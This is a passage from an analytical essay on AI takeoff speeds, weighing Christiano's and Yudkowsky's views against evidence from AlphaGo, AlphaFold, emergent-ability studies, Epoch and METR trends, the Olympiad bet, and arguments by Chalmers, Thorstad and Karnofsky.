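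The feedback must be stronger for a takeoff to fail the test. Suppose each doubling of software quality made research eight times as fast, because the AI systems were more numerous, quicker and better at choosing what to try. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.78/8, or 0.22, times as long as the one before. A one-year doubling would follow one that took about four and a half years, so the takeoff would count as fast. If each doubling made research only four times as fast, the previous doubling would have taken a little over two years, and the takeoff would still count as slow.

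Yudkowsky expects the stronger version because he thinks the builders of the first general AI could give it a hundred times more computing power and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as human ones. The AI could then do far more thinking than went into its original design. Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, so no formula can rule this out. But the argument for a large, sudden gain depends on assumptions about how useful extra intelligence is and how quickly the AI can use new hardware, not on feedback alone.

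A takeoff could also be sudden if people held back from using AI in research and then changed their minds, as Christiano grants, or if one essential human task held up the rest of the work until AI could do it. In both cases, the feedback's potential strength would have been growing before anyone saw its effect.

Feedback is therefore a good reason to expect the gradual phase to be shorter than past exponential trends suggest, and it makes those trends unreliable once AI does most of the research. It is a weaker reason to expect no gradual phase at all. Anyone who predicts a jump still has to explain why extra intelligence would speed up research so much, or why its effects would be held back and then released, while those who predict several years of warning have to explain why the feedback will stay weak enough to allow that much time.

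## Has AI progress been smooth so far?

If Cunningham and colleagues are right, AI had not sped up AI research enough by 2026 to sustain an acceleration. The record so far would then mostly show how AI improves when people do the research. Christiano expects progress in this period to be gradual. Yudkowsky agrees that some measures will look smooth, but he points to a few systems that were far better than their predecessors.

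### AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GPT-3

Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random continuations of a position and favours the moves that most often lead to a win. AlphaGo added neural networks that judged positions and suggested moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. They rated it about 960 points above the strongest of those programs, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79 per cent of games.

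This lead represents nearly five years of progress if Go programs had been gaining 200 points a year, or nearly ten if they had been gaining 100. The writer Gwern argues in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that tree search had stagnated before AlphaGo, and that without neural networks it was still far below human champions in 2021. At the pace of those last slow years, the jump represents more years of progress than the few that Christiano allows.

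AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists have tested such predictions in a contest every two years since 1994, with scores out of 100. DeepMind's *AlphaFold: a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology* (2020) charts the winners' median scores on the hardest proteins. These scores stayed roughly between 30 and 40 from 2006 to 2016, then rose to nearly 60 with the first AlphaFold in 2018 and to 87 with AlphaFold 2 in 2020.

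Rough readings of 35 for 2006 and 59 for 2018 give an average gain of 2 points a year. At that rate, the 28 points gained by 2020 equal fourteen years of progress, and subtracting the two years that had passed leaves a discontinuity of twelve years. Treating the rise since 2016 as the start of a faster trend gives an expected gain of about 9.5 points a year and a discontinuity of only one year. AI Impacts recognises a new trend only after two leaps in a row, so its method favours the larger figure.

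Christiano usually answers that too few people were working on such problems to make the intermediate advances. That is plausible for Go, which has little commercial value. It is less convincing for predicting protein shapes, which had an obvious use for drug companies. A gradualist can say that academic groups on modest budgets did most of the earlier work, but then has to explain why nobody had spent more.

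The dispute over the GPT series of language models is about which measure to use. Yudkowsky thinks these models arrived surprisingly suddenly. In a comment on the published debate, reported by Alexander, Matthew Barnett replied that they mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On a standard collection of news text, GPT-2 scored 35.8 in 2019 and GPT-3 scored 20.5 in 2020.

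Abilities changed much less evenly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 of different sizes. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the largest, with 175 billion, was almost always right. Gwern argues that nobody could have predicted such abilities from the perplexity curve, because a particular score doesn't show that a model will be useful at that point and useless slightly earlier.

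Gwern also thinks the smooth trend needs explaining. On this view, each method follows an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time. Alexander accepts this but replies that progress can be gradual and predictable even when it depends on particular discoveries.

Yudkowsky complains that gradualists point to smooth curves after the fact, then expect the abilities people care about to improve smoothly as well. Christiano answers that he is happy to forecast what people care about directly, including the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its results on any current benchmark (a standard test). This is a fair reply, since such forecasts can turn out to be wrong, but it leaves open whether abilities that nobody has yet measured will also improve smoothly.

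### How can a smooth average hide abrupt parts?

Perplexity is closely related to training loss, the number that developers reduce when they train a language model. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. If data and computing power are plentiful, the loss is proportional to *N* to the power −0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.84, whatever the model's original size.

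Kaplan's scaling law is some of the best evidence for smoothness in AI, but it describes how models improve with size, not over time. If a developer suddenly trained a model a thousand times larger than any before it, the model would fit Kaplan's curve but break the yearly trend. The law also describes an average over all the words in a body of text.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which the average hid sharper changes. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as three-digit addition, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

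Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each one right with the same independent chance, and the examiner gives credit only if all ten are right. The chance of credit is then the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power:

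| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column could rise steadily for years while the right column stayed close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under just two strict scoring rules. When they gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by using a strict scoring rule.

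This only partly helps gradualists. It shows that some jumps were predictable from a measure that gives partial credit, but customers often need the whole job done correctly, as with a payroll, where one wrong digit is an error. If an AI system does a job of 100 steps and gets each right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the job correctly in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds in 90 per cent. Accuracy on each step has risen by less than one percentage point, but an employer might now hand over the job.

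Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same training loss. On some tasks, the models performed no better than chance until the loss fell below a particular value, even under continuous scores.

Eric Michaud and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequency of the *k*th most used skill is proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), the loss that remains after the model has learned *n* skills is roughly proportional to *n* to the power −α. This is the same kind of smooth curve that Kaplan and colleagues found.

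For example, let α equal 1, so that the second skill is used a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often. A model with the first ten skills lacks the skill it needs in 5.8 per cent of cases, which falls to 3.0 per cent with twenty skills and 1.5 per cent with forty. This percentage falls smoothly even though the model gains each skill all at once, because each new skill is a small part of the total.

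Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that worked this way and trained networks on it. The networks learned each part abruptly, but the total loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on some words fell sharply at a particular model size, while the loss on others fell gradually, perhaps because predicting them drew on many skills at once.

This model resembles the one by McNerney and colleagues, in which the costs of many components add up to a smooth total. But training loss weights a skill by how often it helps predict text, not by how much it matters in the world. A skill that helps with one sentence in a million would leave the loss curve almost unchanged, even if it was the last one an AI system needed to run a research project alone. Smooth loss is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's forecast but isn't evidence for it.

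In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models of several sizes, varying only the random starting point among models of the same size. On some tasks, most models either succeeded or failed, and the proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a jump even though the odds of success had changed smoothly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed earlier data and found that performance on practical tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Loss is easy to forecast, and some jumps come from scoring or chance, but forecasters still cannot reliably predict when a particular ability will appear.

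### A step or a steeper slope?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In the scores published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose only 4.2 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.4 points a year. Less than three months later, OpenAI's o1-preview raised it by another 5.9 points. That gain would have taken nearly 1.8 years at the old rate, so o1-preview was a discontinuity of about 1.5 years.

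o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The full version, o1, followed in December 2024 and scored about 12 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in June. Together, the two steps put the index a little over three years ahead of the trend since GPT-4. That falls well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires, but it would matter a great deal to a laboratory that had planned on the old trend.

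These figures use a baseline of two models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* uses more models and estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, o1-preview was only half a year ahead. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of about five points for o1-mini, released on the same day as o1-preview, and that range is nearly as large as the step being measured.

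Epoch AI describes the same period as an acceleration, with the index rising by about 15 points a year after April 2024 instead of 8. Unlike a jump, a change of slope makes the old forecast steadily worse without any single model being a sharp departure from the one before. At these rates, the index would be only 0.6 points above the old trend after one month. After a year it would be 7 points above, or almost eleven months ahead, and after two years it would be 21 months ahead.

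To tell the two apart, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to the data and checked how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Two separate straight lines, one before the break and one after, fit best overall. Because the lines need not meet, this result is compatible with a small step as well as a steeper slope. It counts against a curve that bends upwards continuously, which one would expect if AI had been speeding up its own development all along.

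The steeper line has been quite straight. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the new reasoning methods. This fits Gwern's picture of stacked curves, since progress from the old method was slowing when a new one took over. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year that put Astra less than two months ahead of the trend.

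*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* doubts that such numbers can show an acceleration. The index works like an IQ scale, on which the step from 115 to 130 need not represent the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make steady progress look faster. METR's time horizons sped up by about 40 per cent in October 2024, which seems to confirm the change, but the paper suggests that both measures could share the same fault. Developers choose what to train for partly by looking at benchmarks, and the benchmarks then record the improvement. That is a good reason not to treat the two measures as independent evidence, but a weaker reason to dismiss the change, because it also coincided with a new training method that developers could describe.

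Early in 2026, Todd asked whether a further acceleration had begun. He thought a strong result on multi-step tasks might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers could not sustain. Revenue was accelerating, but mostly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Several months later, Astra fell near the existing trend line, which supports his caution.

### The steepest results of 2026

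Scores on some individual tests rose much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules players must work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, so the lower figure is the one to compare with earlier models.

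A rise from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent in under six months does not clearly refute gradualism, because the test has no trend from before March 2026 and so nobody can say how many years of progress the rise equals. Test designers also look for tasks that current systems fail. New benchmarks therefore tend to start near zero, and scores rise quickly if developers can fix the weakness being tested.

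The choice of scale matters here too. If we treat each score as a chance of success and convert it into odds, the odds were 1 to 199 in March, about 1 to 2.3 in July and about 1.7 to 1 in September. They roughly tripled every month in both periods, so progress on this scale was both very fast and steady. Three readings are too few to prove that the underlying ability grew steadily. Nobody had predicted this smooth curve in March, and it is easy to find one afterwards, as the historian of warships did.

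The results on hacking are harder to dismiss, because the measure matters in itself and has a longer record. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that the newest models did better on its cybersecurity tasks than the earlier trend implied. Breaking into a network usually takes many steps in a row, so steady gains in reliability could produce a steep rise in complete break-ins. That would explain the result, but the break-ins would matter just as much to the network's owner. The result could also reflect another change in the trend's slope, and only results from later models can show whether the lead over the old trend keeps growing.

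METR's time horizon measures AI progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. The horizon reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

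METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has few tasks that long, and if a model completes nearly all of them, METR cannot tell how much harder a task would have to be for the model to fail half the time. Extending the trend from 12 hours in February gives about 17 hours a month and a half later. A model a year ahead of the trend would have a horizon about seventeen times longer, or roughly 290 hours. METR would have reported "at least 16 hours" in either case, so its measurement could not have distinguished a jump of that size from progress on trend.

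### Few large ideas or many small ones?

Smooth results could still come from a few large discoveries. Christiano expects such discoveries to be rare in a field as large as machine learning. Yudkowsky (in Christiano and colleagues) accepts that progress often takes a lot of work, but says that the core group of researchers often does not grow much beyond fifty people.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines where past gains in training efficiency came from. Better algorithms had been estimated to cut the computing power needed for the same result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature accounted for less than another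 tenfold gain, which left most of the estimated improvement unexplained.

They then trained models of increasing size and found that switching from LSTMs to the Transformer helped more as models grew. LSTMs are networks that read text one word at a time, while the Transformer, a 2017 design, compares all the words in a passage directly. With this switch included, they could account for a gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the Transformer. Many of the other innovations helped small and large models about equally.

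The finding supports Yudkowsky's view that ideas come in large jumps and Christiano's view that results improve smoothly. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in small models, and its advantage doubles whenever computing power grows tenfold. After five such increases, it is 64 times as efficient. If those increases take years, a single large discovery produces a long, smooth rise in efficiency. Developers who adopted the design late, when they already had large computers, would see most of the gain at once.

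Ngo had expected this pattern when he argued that ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects. The pattern makes the component model a poor description of AI's efficiency, since that model attributes the gains to many small changes of comparable weight. But the evidence is limited, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to the largest models, and more than two-thirds of the original 22,000 remains unexplained. The period they studied also ends before reasoning models, whose effect on the Epoch index suggests another fairly large innovation.

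### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on that could be tested early enough to matter. This was difficult because Yudkowsky expects fairly steady growth until shortly before disaster. He named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, or the economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly collect on such a bet until disaster was near.

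They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8 per cent of them win gold medals. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the predictions for an AI built before the contest and working under its time limits:

| Event at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
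|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | under 8% | over 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | under 4% | no figure | No |

Christiano defined the hardest problem in advance as the sixth. It would instead be the third if the sixth was geometry, or if the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement).

The exception mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which was algebra, but not the third, which counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points that year. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus gives the cutoff for gold as 29. The systems needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for them.

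Before the 2025 contest, Christiano clarified the terms in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July, submit one proof for each problem and earn its medal without partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. He added that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

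That July, an advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the Olympiad's own graders gave it 35 points, exactly that year's cutoff for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose answers three former medallists had graded. Neither model solved the sixth problem. A reader of Christiano's original post later reported that the market had resolved in favour of gold, with Christiano's confirmation.

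Yudkowsky therefore did better on the medal, but Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem was correct. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the same calculation would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. One commenter thought a factor of 2 was far too strong because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

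Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, which implies a Bayes factor of 2.3. He had also said that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. A factor of 1.5, for instance, would raise his probability from 30 to 39 per cent.

Christiano's reason for updating was that a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the slow, smooth improvement of machine learning. That reason fits poorly with how the medals were won. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover might win in a year with convenient problems, but the winners were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. One mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) pointed out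 that METR's trend implied that AI would be solving problems that take people about an hour and a half around then. If so, machine learning had improved smoothly and faster than Christiano expected.

The scores show no large jump either. The best result rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, a difference of one problem, although working in ordinary language under a strict time limit was a substantial advance. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the 2025 exam was unusual. The American team's coach rates problems from 5 to 50 for difficulty, and the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, while the unsolved one was rated 50. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, and Gemini one rated 30. The 2025 models could therefore pass the gold threshold without solving anything harder than earlier systems had, and the exam had no problems rated between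 25 and 50 to test whether they could solve harder ones.

Christiano had warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving when he made it. Taking Yudkowsky's side also didn't require accepting his theory of intelligence, because a gradualist who expected faster progress in mathematics would have won the same bet. One commenter believed in 2022 that most people in deep learning would have put the chance above 16 per cent, and Christiano was uneasy that his own view was the unusual one.

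## Whom have other writers asked to prove their case?

Forecasts updated on a result like the Olympiad medal still depend on the forecaster's starting assumptions. Writers outside the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky have chosen other starting assumptions, and some were arguing about a different claim.

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, separated two claims that are often blurred together as "hard takeoff". According to the wiki article *Sudden emergence*, he coined the term "sudden emergence" for a future in which AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until a sudden jump produces extremely capable ones. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes this from an "explosive aftermath", in which AGI changes suddenly after it arrives.

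AGI could emerge suddenly without improving explosively afterward, and vice versa. For example, the best AI system could go overnight from answering letters to running companies, then improve at an ordinary pace. Christiano expects something close to the reverse, with AGI emerging gradually and then improving explosively, while Yudkowsky expects both sudden emergence and explosive improvement. Even with a strong argument that AGI will improve itself quickly, Yudkowsky would therefore still have to show that it will emerge suddenly.

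Garfinkel complained that people had relied on the classic arguments for sudden emergence without examining them closely. His criticism puts the burden of proof on anyone who still uses those arguments. Some readers answered that the arguments are sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally.

A better objection is that the case for smooth progress had not received much scrutiny either. In 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of jumps extremely low, but it found more of them when it searched more thoroughly. Garfinkel also warned that a community may be bad at judging new arguments if it took years to notice flaws in its old ones, and his warning applies to gradualists too.

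### Must doubters name an obstacle?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the case for superintelligence in three steps:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

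Each step of Chalmers's argument holds "absent defeaters". By a defeater he means something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Pollock uses the same word for a reason to give up a belief. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because then he would be claiming little more than that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

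He defends the second step by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Programmers can improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm and train it for longer. Some methods of producing intelligence cannot be extended. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not create geniuses, and a more accurate copy of a human brain would not be cleverer than the original.

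Chalmers bases the third step on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

Although this argument seems to make superintelligence the default, Chalmers asks both sides to defend their predictions. Doubters should say where the argument fails. Intelligence may have a ceiling, for example, or each improvement may make the next one smaller. AI may get better at programming without getting better at science or politics, or people may decide not to build it. Those who predict an intelligence explosion must make the case that no such obstacle exists. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or active prevention.

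Chalmers's timetable also makes his claim easier to defend. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. Prinz (2013) points out that, on these terms, superintelligence won't arrive in the lifetime of anyone now alive, unless people find ways to live much longer. Chalmers chose long periods out of caution, and thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. But if each of those steps took thirty years, the takeoff would be slow even on Bostrom's scale. A reader could therefore accept Chalmers's argument and still agree with Christiano about whether AI progress will include a sudden jump.

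The proportionality thesis is the weakest part of Chalmers's argument. Chalmers supports it by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in their ability to design things determined whether they produced a computer or nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Turing's ability may also have been more than slightly above average, given how great an achievement the computer was.

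These are good objections to the evidence for the thesis, but an intelligence explosion doesn't need the thesis to hold exactly. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. If the gains go on halving, they never add up to more than about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. If they shrink more slowly, the result is very different:

| Each gain, as a share of the one before | Total growth, starting with a gain of 10% |
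|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 7 times |
| 98% | 130 times |
| 99% | 17,000 times |
| 100% | No limit |

Chalmers suggests that a hundred times human intelligence might count as superintelligence. Intelligence would pass that mark if gains shrank by 2 per cent a generation, but would stop far short of it if they shrank by 5 per cent. Because returns can diminish and still allow an explosion, citing diminishing returns does not prove the doubters' case. Showing that returns were high at some point in the past does not prove the believers' case either. Both sides need an estimate of how fast returns fall, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to supply in 2026.

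Thorstad finds the same gap in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates how fast intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into designing AI by how much AI resists improvement. He imagines that the first AI is a digital copy of a human brain. Its makers could quickly simplify it to run faster, or copy other brains. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might be fast, but he sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns.

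### How extraordinary is the claim?

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on believers in the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude smarter than people. He says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability. The maxim then follows from Bayes' theorem, since a claim with a low prior needs a large Bayes factor to become likely. But the maxim does not determine how low the prior should be, and Thorstad gives no number.

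He explains why he thinks it is low. Growth of 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to multiply anything by a thousand, and doubling every two years takes 20. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Extrapolating this kind of growth has misled people before. A famous model published in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now 2026 and the population is a little over eight billion.

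Thorstad also cites evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Researchers kept computer chips improving at the same rate from 1971 to 2014, but only by increasing their effort to make up for an eighteenfold fall in productivity. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

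He is less convincing when he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in rating mean exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had already warned that almost any argument about growing intelligence can fail if one changes the scale.

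Thorstad asks believers to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, is a good candidate because it doubled about every 89 days from 2024. Thorstad could reply that task length is not the same as intelligence, and that spending on AI was also growing exponentially.

The choice of scale matters here as well. If an AI system's accuracy on each step of a job rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing (its time horizon) doubles, from 69 to 138. Neither accuracy nor the time horizon is the true measure of intelligence, so we can't judge how extraordinary the hypothesis is from how fast either one grows.

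Thorstad's conclusion has also become somewhat milder. In the abstract of a 2022 working paper, he called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", but in the published version he called them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits his replies to Chalmers and Bostrom better, because those replies weaken arguments for an explosion but can't show that there won't be one. He still says in the published paper that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, and for that claim he has to rely on his evidence about falling research productivity, bottlenecks and physical limits.

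The burden of proof that Thorstad assigns falls on both sides of the dispute about gradual progress, since Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an intelligence explosion. It would not fall on someone who predicted that a single jump would put one laboratory far ahead and that progress would then slow. Thorstad acknowledges in a note that sharp leaps could in theory lead quickly to superintelligence, but says only that someone would have to develop the argument further.

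### Karnofsky's starting probabilities

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, starts from the same maxim about extraordinary claims but thinks that transformative AI in the next few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. He focuses mainly on AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He suggests that when people find a forecast too wild to believe, they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look unlikely. For example, if somebody says their start-up will be the next Google, we think of all the other start-ups. Karnofsky works through several such comparisons for AI to find the starting probability each one gives.

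Karnofsky gives a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century in history. The comparison least favourable to this estimate is with other centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation could last billions of years, the chance is less than 1 in 10 million.

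Karnofsky replies that most of those centuries had small populations and hardly any technological progress. He finds it reasonable to give a 10 per cent chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, or about 1 in 1,000 for each century. To raise that to his own estimate of 15 to 30 per cent, he needs evidence with a Bayes factor between about 180 and 430. This is a heavy burden of proof, but a prior of 1 in 10 million would require a factor of nearly two million.

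One reader pointed out that these figures are priors for this being the most important century, rather than for transformative AI. The prior for transformative AI alone should be higher, because AI could transform the world this century even if later revolutions matter more.

Karnofsky's second comparison is directly about AI. He cites a report by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to run, that estimated the chance of AGI from how much time and effort people had spent trying to build it without success. The method grew out of an old puzzle about how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far.

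Laplace's rule gives a crude version. If researchers have tried for 65 years without success, the chance that they succeed in the next 15 is 15/81, or about 19 per cent. If they had tried for 10,000 years, it would be about 0.15 per cent. Failure over a few decades is weak evidence that something will take centuries. The report's more careful method gives lower figures, which can be set beside Karnofsky's own:

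| By the year | Chance of AGI from effort alone | Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI | Bayes factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | about 67% | about 8 |

AGI and transformative AI are not quite the same, and the report's figures range widely, from 1 to 18 per cent for 2036. Still, a factor of 7 or 8 is a much smaller burden than a factor of 180. The result also depends less than one might expect on when the effort began, because even if people have in some sense been trying to build AGI since civilisation began, a large part of all the research time and computing power will fall in the coming decades.

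The third comparison is with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while transformative AI might make it grow by 100 per cent a year or more. Karnofsky says this contrast makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. But growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and one model that extends the acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

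Thorstad's population example is a good reason to distrust that projection. A hyperbola fitted world population well until the middle of the twentieth century, when people began to have fewer children. Karnofsky quotes a similar warning from the economic model's author that falling birth rates could hold back the acceleration unless robots replace workers. Karnofsky uses the projection only to argue that explosive growth would not be unprecedented in kind, and it is good enough for that.

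Karnofsky also answers the claim that experts have always thought human-level AI was imminent. According to the history he cites, expectations were probably too high from 1956 to 1973, but after about 1973 few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The excitement of the early 1980s was more about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If this history is right, experts made one large mistake rather than a long series of them, which is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing every later forecast.

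Karnofsky's hardest problem is choosing between his comparisons, which give burdens of proof that differ by a factor of more than twenty. He objects that some sceptical rules are too general. If people refuse to believe anyone who says their cause is hugely important, those who do live in the most important century will reach the wrong conclusion. That is true, but a rule can fail in one exceptional century and still be right in all the others. His better argument is that we already know this century is unusual, because AI research began so recently and is growing so fast.

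None of these starting probabilities measures how likely a sudden jump is. Transformative AI could arrive by 2060 through long, gradual progress or in a single jump. The projection of explosive growth even assumes a continuous curve. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's dates still needs another argument to decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

### Does slow adoption make gradual change the default?

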